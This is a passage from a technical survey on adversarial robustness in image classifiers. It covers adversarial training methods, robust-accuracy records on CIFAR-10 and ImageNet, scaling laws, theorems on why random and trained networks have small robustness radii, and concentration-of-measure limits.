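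The radius is roughly the margin divided by the gradient, and adversarial training seems to reduce both. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that robust networks assign a probability of 60% to 70% to the correct class on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. A drop from 95% to 65% cuts the correct class's lead in score over all the other classes combined to about a fifth. If the networks in the table follow this pattern, a radius eight times larger means that the lead falls about 35 times more slowly on the way to the boundary, so the larger radius comes entirely from the smaller gradient.

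### Why radii end up near the training ε

The objective covers only points within ε of an image. Once the lead is well above zero throughout that region, moving the boundary further away barely reduces the loss. But the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the lead at the edge of the region grows, so training tends to push the boundary somewhat beyond the region.

When the boundary is closer than ε, training may fail to move it outwards. Suppose the lead at distance t is 2 − t, so the radius is 2, and training uses ε = 4. The lead at distance 4 is then −2. An update that changes the lead to 0.5 − 0.5t raises this value to −1.5, which improves the training objective but halves the radius to 1.

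*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this for a loss based on the lead. If ε equals the radius, a successful update can't shrink the radius. If ε is smaller, the update increases a lower bound on the radius, and if ε is larger, it increases only an upper bound.

They also measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under many PGD attacks. The last column of the table gives the median radius of correctly classified images, estimated by interpolating between those accuracies.

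| Training | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 8.8/255 |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 11.7/255 |
| PGD, ε rising to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 13.4/255 |
| MMA, limit 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 9.3/255 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 10.1/255 |

Training at ε = 8/255 puts the median radius just beyond 8/255, but when ε is larger, the median falls short of it. With ε fixed at 24/255 from the start, the network stayed at about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing. Raising ε gradually avoided this.

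On MNIST, where larger radii are easier to reach, the training ε has a clearer effect. Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 0.3 and found that accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that value. In Bosman and colleagues' tests, a convolutional network trained with ε = 0.1 was 40.6% accurate under attacks with ε = 0.2 and 0.5% accurate with ε = 0.3. The same architecture trained with ε = 0.3 was still 93.0% accurate under attacks with ε = 0.3.

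### Training at each image's own radius

Ding and colleagues propose Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, which replaces the shared ε with an estimate of each image's current radius. For every correctly classified training image, the method runs PGD and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. It reduces the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away from the image. It stops doing this once the image's radius exceeds a chosen limit. Misclassified images get ordinary training.

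Ding and colleagues used a strong ℓ2 attack to track the radii of 500 training images during training. With PGD training at a perturbation size of 2.5, some radii grew beyond 2.5, but 37.8% were still below 0.05 at the end. With MMA training and a limit of 3.0, 20.4% were below 0.05. They count a misclassified image as having a radius of zero, so part of this difference may reflect fewer training errors with MMA.

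MMA's main advantage is that it is less sensitive to the chosen size limit, which can be as high as 32/255 without ruining clean accuracy. But its median radius in the table is only slightly larger than that of PGD training at 8/255. TRADES, which adds a loss term that rewards stable predictions, does better at 8/255, although Ding and colleagues tested a downloaded TRADES network instead of training their own.

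### Gradient penalties

Another way to enlarge the radius is to penalise the gradient directly. For a very small ε, the highest loss near an image is approximately

L(x) + ε · ‖∇L(x)‖q

where q is the dual norm from the linear radius formula. Adding the gradient's norm to the loss therefore approximates adversarial training without running an attack. The Jacobian regularisation of Jakubovitz and Giryes is a related method that penalises the gradients of all the class scores.

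The approximation fails when the gradient changes between the image and the boundary. Ding and colleagues object to methods that control the gradient only at the training images for this reason, and note that such methods had not achieved strong robustness. PGD training takes more computation because it searches for high losses throughout the region around each image.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

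Most later results come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. The table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has improved. The 2017 figure was measured with PGD and would probably be slightly lower under AutoAttack.

| Year | Network | Additional images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wide ResNet | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
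| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last network is from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Later that year, in *MeanSparse*, Amini and colleagues raised the record to 75.28% by taking a network that had already been adversarially trained and replacing activations close to their average with that average.

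On ImageNet at 4/255, the best robust accuracy rose from about 38% in 2020 to 59.6% in 2023. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) then raised it 11.4 points to about 71% by training a very large vision transformer on about a billion web images. These figures aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the permitted change is half as large and the images have about 49 times as many input values.

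### Data, model size and compute

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect more data to improve robustness. In its main model, the two classes are clouds of points whose centres lie opposite each other across the origin.

Suppose inputs have 3,072 values, each 1 or −1 at a class centre, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier that uses a single training example as its weights gets about 98% of new points right, because most of the noise averages out. But the noise also makes the weights about four times larger in magnitude, on average, than those of the ideal classifier, so the typical ℓ∞ radius is only about 0.25. Averaging 100 examples removes most of the noise from the weights and raises the radius to about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

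Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise, one example is enough for high ordinary accuracy in this model. For high robust accuracy, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows with the input dimension n as ε²√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

Results on real images also suggest that data matter a great deal. An older leaderboard table in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists a PreActResNet-18 with 58.5% robust accuracy after training with 100 million generated images. That is a percentage point below the 2019 WideResNet, which has about three times as many parameters. The training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

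Bartoldson and colleagues separated the factors more carefully. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images of varying quality from several generators. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula of this form:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. B and E also depend on image quality.

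With high-quality images, the best network size N and dataset size D both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so with ten times the compute, each should be about three times larger. With the lowest-quality images, additional images help less, so more of the extra compute should go into the network.

By this formula, the 2023 record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their 73.7% result required more compute.

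### The predicted ceiling and the human test

The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as Bartoldson and colleagues used to train their best network. The formula accurately predicted results for two datasets that they had left out of the fit, but those results were within the range of their experiments. The predicted ceiling is far outside that range, so its exact value could easily be wrong.

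To check whether such a ceiling is plausible, they examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers got it right or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their original label. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

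If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The agreement between the two ceilings may be partly a coincidence. The sample was very small, with only three people, all researchers from the team. They misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, which accounts for roughly a third of their shortfall. Still, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target at this ε because some of the images are invalid.

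### Radii that are too large

A network that kept its original prediction on those invalid images would score better on the benchmark, but its radius there would be too large, because people would disagree with the prediction.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the label people gave but not the predictions of adversarially trained and certified networks. They found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more prone to this error.

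The MNIST classes are far enough apart for a network to classify every training image correctly with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.36. But a well-placed change smaller than 0.36 might turn an image of one digit into an image of another that is not in the dataset. The network would then misclassify the changed image, even if a verifier had proved its prediction stable, and test accuracy may not reveal the error.

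### Norms not used in training

A radius in either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm guarantees only a small radius in the other. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.031, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255.

In practice, more protection can carry over from one norm to another. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3 kept fairly good accuracy under PGD attacks of ℓ2 size 4.5. That result may overstate its robustness, since different ℓ2 attacks can give widely different results on robust MNIST networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes tests of ten CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench ℓ∞ leaderboard with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and concludes that testing in several norms reveals worst-case failures that testing in one norm misses.

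### Whether the loss of accuracy is inherent

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and finds that adversarial training substantially reduces clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether this reduction is unavoidable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that gaining robustness can require giving up accuracy. In a version of their example, one input value matches the label, 1 or −1, 95% of the time. Another 3,072 values each have a mean of 0.054 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging these weak values predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy, but shifting each by 0.108 toward the opposite label reverses their means and makes the prediction almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first value resists this attack but is only 95% accurate.

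Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, so they attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods. Another possible explanation, based on Schmidt and colleagues' result, is that training needs far more data to find such a classifier.

Progress on CIFAR-10 favours these explanations at 8/255. Between 2017 and 2024, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 93.7% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 73.7%, so better training and more data improved both. *VanillaBench* includes a network trained for ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5 whose clean accuracy is 0.17 points higher than its ordinary counterpart's. But the best ordinary networks have close to 100% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so there is still some loss at 8/255. Some loss is probably unavoidable at larger ε, because more of the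 permitted changes alter what the image shows.

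## Architecture, width, depth and number of parameters

Researchers usually change a network's architecture and its training together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Networks with random weights show the effect of architecture alone, because they haven't been trained. In these networks, a perturbation with a norm of about 1/√n times the input's norm, where n is the number of input values, is usually enough to flip the prediction. Width, activation function and convolution have little effect on this ratio. The number of parameters appears to matter more once a network has to fit data.

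### Why a random network has a small radius

Take a network with n inputs of size about 1, so that the input x has length √n, and one hidden layer of k ReLU units. Draw every hidden weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/n, give each unit a random sign aᵢ, and scale the sum:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x)

The sign of f(x) is the prediction. Each wᵢ·x is a sum of n terms with variance about 1/n, so its typical size is about 1. The random signs make the k terms partly cancel, so their sum is about √k and f(x) is about 1. The gradient is a similar sum of weight vectors of length about 1, so its length is also about 1. Dividing the margin |f(x)| by the gradient's length gives a radius of about 1, for an input of length √n.

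For a wide network of this kind, the estimate is distributed as the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so its median is 0.67 for any n. An input with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has length 55 on this scale, so the median is 1.2% of that length. A step in a random direction is far less effective, because only about 1/√n of its length lies along the gradient.

### From shrinking layers to any width

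The estimate holds only if the gradient barely changes over the step. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, first proved a result of this kind in the ℓ2 norm. They studied fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, which keeps the gradient's length above a constant throughout a neighbourhood of the input. For any fixed input and most random weights, following the gradient for a distance of order ‖x‖/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, flips the prediction.

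For random networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example, without requiring the layers to narrow. With smooth units, moving a distance R changes the gradient by only about R/√n, ignoring logarithms, where n is the input dimension. In 3,072 dimensions, a step of length 1 changes the gradient by around 2%, so the network is almost linear at that scale. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 argument, at least for untrained networks. With ReLU units, a step in a single direction that doesn't depend on the input also works.

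*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the proof to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The constants in the bound grow exponentially with depth. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is necessary. If the depth grows as a power of n, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function, whose radius is large only because it gives almost every input the same prediction.

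These proofs still required the width to be less than exponential in n, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be more robust. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed this limit on width. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, and it allows almost any activation function. However, the scale of the input can matter. If each unit computes ReLU(t − 1) and the input's norm is much smaller than √n, every unit outputs zero, and a small change to the input leaves the output the same.

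### The proof for convolutional networks

A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position in the image, so it has far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected layer of the same size. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that the distance is still of order ‖x‖/√n. The proof requires a fixed depth, a number of channels that doesn't grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but includes smooth versions of it.

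The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability for some constants a and C:

1. The network's output at x is no larger than a in absolute value.
2. The gradient at x has length at least C.
3. At every point within 2a/C of x, the gradient differs from the gradient at x by at most C/3.

Together, the last two lemmas keep the gradient's length at 2C/3 or more throughout the ball. If the output is positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers it by at least

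(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the output crosses zero. With a = 2 and C = 0.5, for instance, the path has length 8, the gradient is always at least 1/3, and the output falls by at least 2.67. Neither constant grows with the image, while the image's length grows as √n. Daniely and Mehalel show with some further work that a single step also suffices.

The third lemma requires a limit on how much each convolutional layer can stretch its input. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so its large matrix splits into small blocks whose size depends on the number of channels. Standard results on random matrices then bound each block.

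### A lower bound for random networks

These theorems all give upper bounds on the radius. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves a lower bound for infinitely wide random networks with any mix of convolutional layers, fully connected layers, skip connections and pooling. If the n input values are about 1, the ℓ1 radius is at least of order √n with high probability, ignoring logarithms. Since ‖δ‖1 is at most √n·‖δ‖2 and at most n·‖δ‖∞, the ℓ2 radius is at least of order 1 and the ℓ∞ radius at least of order 1/√n.

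The ℓ2 result matches the upper bounds, so the radius scales as 1/√n times the input's length. For large n, the ℓ1 result also rules out flipping the prediction by changing one pixel by 1, which an ℓ2 radius of 1 doesn't. Under the ℓ1 bound, the changes to all pixels must add up to about √n to flip the prediction.

The formula's constants are too loose to give useful numbers. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a network without pooling, it guarantees an ℓ1 radius of 0.21 with probability one half. That implies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.004, compared with the typical 0.67 for the network with one hidden layer. Reducing the image's resolution from 32 by 32 positions to 8 by 8 before the final layer also cuts the guaranteed radius to a quarter, although the true radius may not fall as much.

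### What training changes

De Palma and colleagues attacked networks with the same residual architecture before and after training. On MNIST, where the networks learned to separate odd from even digits, training hardly changed the typical distance from a real image to an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, where they learned to separate two groups of five classes, training cut that distance to roughly a third. In a smaller experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained MNIST networks with two to eight layers. With images scaled to length 28, most of the adversarial examples they found were a few units from the original image.

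The radius can therefore keep the same order of magnitude after ordinary training, but the theorems don't apply to the trained weights. A network trained on two nearly identical images with different labels must have a small radius at one of them, whatever the lower bound for random weights. Adversarial training can push the radius above the upper bound for random weights, because it can enlarge the radius several times without changing the architecture.

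Near-linearity also seems to hold only partly in trained networks, a case Bartlett and colleagues left open. In a nearly linear network, the distance to the decision boundary along the gradient would be about the same as the shortest distance to it. On CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues found that the distance along the gradient was more than twice the shortest distance on average.

### The law of robustness

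A network needs more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit them at all. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved this for m training examples with n input values each. If a network has N parameters and fits the labels more closely than their noise should allow, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L is, ignoring constants and logarithms, at least

(ε/σ) · √(m·n / N)

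Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and the average squared error on the training data is ε below σ². The inputs have length about 1. To keep L near 1, the network needs about m·n parameters, whereas about m are usually enough to fit the data.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Otherwise a small, smooth function might fit them perfectly.
- The inputs come from an isoperimetric distribution or a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most inputs. Gaussian distributions in many dimensions have this property.
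- The outputs change smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, either 1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, is nearly constant over most inputs, so it outputs at least one of the two labels with probability at most about exp(−n/L²). About half the examples have that label, so the function fits all m examples with probability at most about exp(−mn/L²). A network with N parameters can represent only about exp(N) noticeably different functions, so N must be at least about mn/L² for one of them to fit.

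A simple construction shows that roughly m·n parameters are also enough. It places a smooth bump at each training example, with the label as its height. This takes n coordinates and one height per example, or m(n + 1) parameters in total.

### An estimate for MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so m·n is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the relevant dimension is smaller than 784, because digits occupy a small part of the input space. A dimension between 15 and 150 gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters. They compare this range with results from the 2017 work by Mądry and colleagues, where the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million.

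For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as in the robust networks of the time. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative. The MNIST comparison is a weak test because many results would fit a tenfold range of possible dimensions. It also compares different quantities, since the theorem concerns training error and an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks.

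The law also puts little constraint on the radius at a typical image, because a Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data even though its average squared gradient is exponentially small. In that case, the steep regions may be tiny and far from most images.

The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise, for instance because training stopped early. The 2023 record network for CIFAR-10 has 267 million parameters and was trained on 50 million generated images. Even with a dimension of 15, m·n would be 750 million, well above the number of parameters. This doesn't contradict the law, because the network may not have fitted its training labels closely enough for the law to apply.

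The law gives no firm reason to prefer deep networks to wide ones. In its general form for D layers, the bound falls by a factor of √D, but this advantage almost disappears if the product of the layers' largest stretching factors stays moderate. A convolutional weight counts as one parameter, however many positions share it. The bound also applies to a small network trained to copy a large one.

### Later versions of the law

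Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that holds for arbitrary bounded data. For m examples in n dimensions and a network with N parameters, the bound is of order √(m/N), without the earlier factor of √n. Keeping it constant requires only about m parameters, so the much larger requirement of about mn depends on the data being isoperimetric. They also proved a bound of order m^(1/n) that applies to functions of any size. For MNIST, m^(1/n) is 1.01 with 784 dimensions and about 2 with 15, so this bound matters only when the number of examples is exponentially large in the dimension.

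*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the Lipschitz constant to the gap between robustness on training data and on new data. Suppose the label noise has variance 0.25 and a network's average squared error on the training data is 0.09. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, an input change of length 0.1 can move its output by at most 0.1, so its worst-case training error is at most (√0.09 + 0.1)², or 0.16. Its expected error on new data is at least 0.25, even without an attack. A smooth network that fits noise must therefore look more robust on its training data than it is on new data. Extra parameters may make such a fit possible, but they can't remove this gap.

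### Width, depth and initial weights in trained networks

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST with the same schedule, varying the width from 16 to 16,384 units and the depth from 2 to 10 layers. They measured the average change in the scores under small random changes to the input. This average depends mainly on the size of the gradient, the denominator of the radius formula, and doesn't include the margin.

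At every depth, sensitivity first rose with width and then fell. Earlier theoretical bounds grew steadily with width, but they were upper bounds, so the fall doesn't contradict them. Networks with one hidden layer that started from extremely small weights, which change a great deal during training, were much less sensitive, and their sensitivity fell steadily with width.

The effect of depth on sensitivity depended on the initial weights. Each ReLU layer discards about half of the signal's energy. Sensitivity rose with depth under He initialisation, which uses larger weights to compensate for this loss, and fell under LeCun initialisation, which doesn't compensate. In the theory by Zhu and colleagues, the bound for ten layers is 16 times smaller with LeCun initialisation than with He.

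That reduction does not necessarily mean a larger radius. Before training, scaling down the weights of a ReLU network without biases shrinks the margin and the gradient by the same factor, so the radius doesn't change. Whether LeCun initialisation enlarges the radius after training depends on the margin, which this measure does not include.

The verified MNIST radii from Bosman and colleagues include the margin. In each of three pairs of their ordinarily trained networks with the same depth, the network that was twice as wide had a larger mean ℓ∞ radius on test images, by 0.004 to 0.010. Depth had no consistent effect. With 256 units per layer, going from two hidden layers to four roughly doubled the mean radius, but going to six didn't raise it further. There is only one network of each size, so differences of a few thousandths could be due to chance.

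### Size under adversarial training

Larger networks have a clearer advantage under adversarial training. Bubeck and Sellke based their estimate on MNIST results that show this advantage, and they cite several later experiments in which size improved robust accuracy more than it usually improves ordinary accuracy. A small network may be able to separate the original images but not the full neighbourhoods around them.

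Zhu and colleagues, however, cite a theoretical result by Hassani and Javanmard that too many parameters hurt robustness to attacks on new data in random-feature models, which train only their final layer. In image classifiers, the best size depends on the data and compute available. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the 2023 CIFAR-10 record network was too large for its compute.

### Activation functions and types of architecture

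For random networks, smooth and ReLU units give distances of the same order. In trained networks, the activation function can affect which solution training reaches, as in the experiments by Min and Vidal. MeanSparse changed the activations of a network that had already been trained, so its small gain came from the activations alone. A new activation function can also make attacks fail without enlarging the radius, as k-Winners-Take-All did, so gains from such changes should be tested with several attacks.

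In the attack and verification results for ordinarily trained networks, convolutional networks had larger distances on average than fully connected ones on MNIST, but smaller distances on CIFAR-10. The networks also differed in depth and possibly in training, so convolution may not be the cause. Most of the differences were less than a factor of two, while adversarial training changed the median CIFAR-10 radius about eightfold.

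A vision transformer holds the ImageNet record for robust accuracy, but it was trained on far more images than usual, so this result doesn't establish whether a convolutional network with the same data and training would have a smaller radius.

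## Input dimension

Several 2018 theorems on adversarial examples show that when inputs are spread evenly enough through a high-dimensional space, almost all of them lie close to the decision boundary of any classifier. Real images are not spread that evenly, so the theorems guarantee little about them. In experiments, attacks on higher-resolution images need smaller changes per pixel, but the ℓ2 length of the whole change usually grows.

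### Concentration of measure

Suppose someone paints the southern half of a globe, then extends the paint north of the equator by 5% of the globe's radius. The extra strip covers 2.5% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same strip covers nearly all of the northern half, leaving 0.3% of the surface bare. In n dimensions, a random point's distance from the center along any one axis is typically about 1/√n of the radius, or 1.8% here, so nearly every point lies close to the equator.

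For any region that covers half the sphere, at least 99.7% of all points lie in it or within 0.05 of it. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It holds for every such region because the half sphere gains the least area of them all when its edge moves outwards by a fixed distance.

If a classifier assigns at most half the sphere to class A, then at most 0.3% of the sphere can be in A's region and more than 0.05 from its boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

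### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this effect on an artificial problem in which the two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. Yet PGD along the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

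They proved that the error rate limits this distance. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

with Φ⁻¹ as in the certificate for randomised smoothing. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10. Doubling the limit requires reducing the error rate to about one in 600,000. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were all close to the limit for each network's error rate.

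This limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. One of the designs, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, separated the spheres perfectly when trained on 50 million points. When it was trained on one million, the ellipsoid had the wrong width along most of its 500 axes, but these errors in width cancelled so well at typical points that the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. When the inputs had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors on the ReLU network.

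On MNIST, unlike on the spheres, a low error rate is compatible with much larger distances than ordinary training produces. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a random digit, by cutting off the digits at one end of the direction in which they vary most. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3.

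### From a few errors to errors near almost every input

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any space in which measure concentrates. They use the concentration function α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a region containing at least half of all inputs. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, α(0.042) is just under 1%. For a classifier with an error rate of 1%, the proof takes two steps:

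1. Suppose at least half of all inputs were farther than 0.042 from every error. Fewer than 1% of inputs could then lie farther than 0.042 from that half. But the errors make up 1% of inputs and all lie farther away, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs have an error within 0.042.
2. Those inputs now form a region containing more than half of the total, so at least 99% of all inputs lie within another 0.042 of it.

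At least 99% of inputs are therefore within a distance of 0.084 of an error. The same method works for inputs made of independent features, with distance measured by the number of features changed. With 10,000 features and an error rate of 1%, changing about 300 features is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs.

When a correctly classified input has an error nearby, the model may predict the same label for both points, with only the true label changing. Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a version of their result for changes of prediction, which is closer to the robustness radius.

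### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images come from a generative model, which turns a list of d random normal values into an image. If the generator's Lipschitz constant is L and no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images with a robustness radius of at most η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / (2L²))

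For η = 2L, this is 83%. The limit applies even to a perfect classifier, and the number of pixels doesn't appear in it. The size of the change relative to the image depends on d, the number of values that the generator starts from. If the generator preserves typical lengths and L is 1, an image has a length of about √d. A change of length 2 is then 20% of the image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

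The theorem also gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images and no class is too large, then for at least 81% of images, a single change of size 2L alters both predictions.

To compare the limit with real networks, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10. For this generator, the theory implies that at least a quarter of images have a radius below 10% of the typical image length. A quarter of the measured radii were below 0.02% for an ordinary Wide ResNet and below 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. These values are 500 and 50 times smaller than the theoretical limit, so the generator's geometry can't explain them. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative, which would make the limit too high.

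### A limit for every classifier on the unit cube

With pixels between 0 and 1, every possible image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit for any classifier on this cube. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class, then the share of the class that it misclassifies or that has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

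1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

This exponent comes from the proof. The printed theorem has a different one because of a misprint, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the fraction is 0.0432 / 6.283, or 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of the class's images are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within distance 1. The reasoning is the same as for the sphere. Inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half the cube, and points within distance 1 of them fill at least 99.3%. At most 0.7% of the cube is therefore safe from a change of length 1, and a class with density at most U can have at most 0.7% × U of its images there.

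Two classes that both had U = 1 would be identical, so no classifier could tell them apart. If each class fills a different half of the cube, U is 2 and the guarantee is still 98.6%.

The dimension n doesn't appear in this formula. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough for almost every image at any n, while the cube's diagonal has length √n, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a standard ImageNet image. The limit therefore shrinks only relative to the size of the cube as n grows.

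The same formula holds for ℓ∞, but it is useless at the usual attack sizes. At ε = 8/255 and U = 1, it gives a negative share. The ℓ∞ radius need not shrink as the number of pixels grows, so this isn't a weakness of the proof. For example, if images are evenly spread over the cube and a classifier decides only by whether the first pixel is above 0.5, its ℓ∞ radius averages 0.25 however many other pixels there are.

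### Real image classes fill almost none of the cube

The main objection to the cube theorem is that U is enormous for real images. At ε = 1, the guarantee disappears once U exceeds 145. Restricting each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values to a range of width 0.9 reduces the available volume to about 10⁻¹⁴¹, which raises U to at least 10¹⁴⁰. The formula then gives no guarantee for changes shorter than about 10. Real classes are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

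Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how little space real classes occupy. They fitted a box around each class's images, with sides along the directions in which the class varies, and computed λ, defined so that the box's volume is exp(−λn). The table gives λ averaged over classes at the lowest and highest resolutions they used for this test.

| Dataset | λ at 32 by 32 | λ at 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|
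| VegSeed (vegetable seeds) | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 (meals) | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB (AI-generated images) | 1.28 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of the box therefore shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. Shafahi and colleagues' formula then guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change per input value exceeds roughly λ/π. This threshold is 0.25 at the lower resolution and 0.93 at the higher one, where it nearly amounts to turning every black value white. Actual attacks on these datasets needed a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

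The exact values of λ are uncertain. The box method needs more images than input values, so each class was expanded to at least 30,000 images with flips, crops, compression and similar changes. VegSeed has only 300 original images per class. A 96 by 96 image has 27,648 input values, and a sample only slightly larger than that makes the box too thin in some directions. This may explain part of the increase in λ with resolution. But the volumes are so small that correcting for it probably wouldn't make the theorem useful.

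### When a robust classifier can exist

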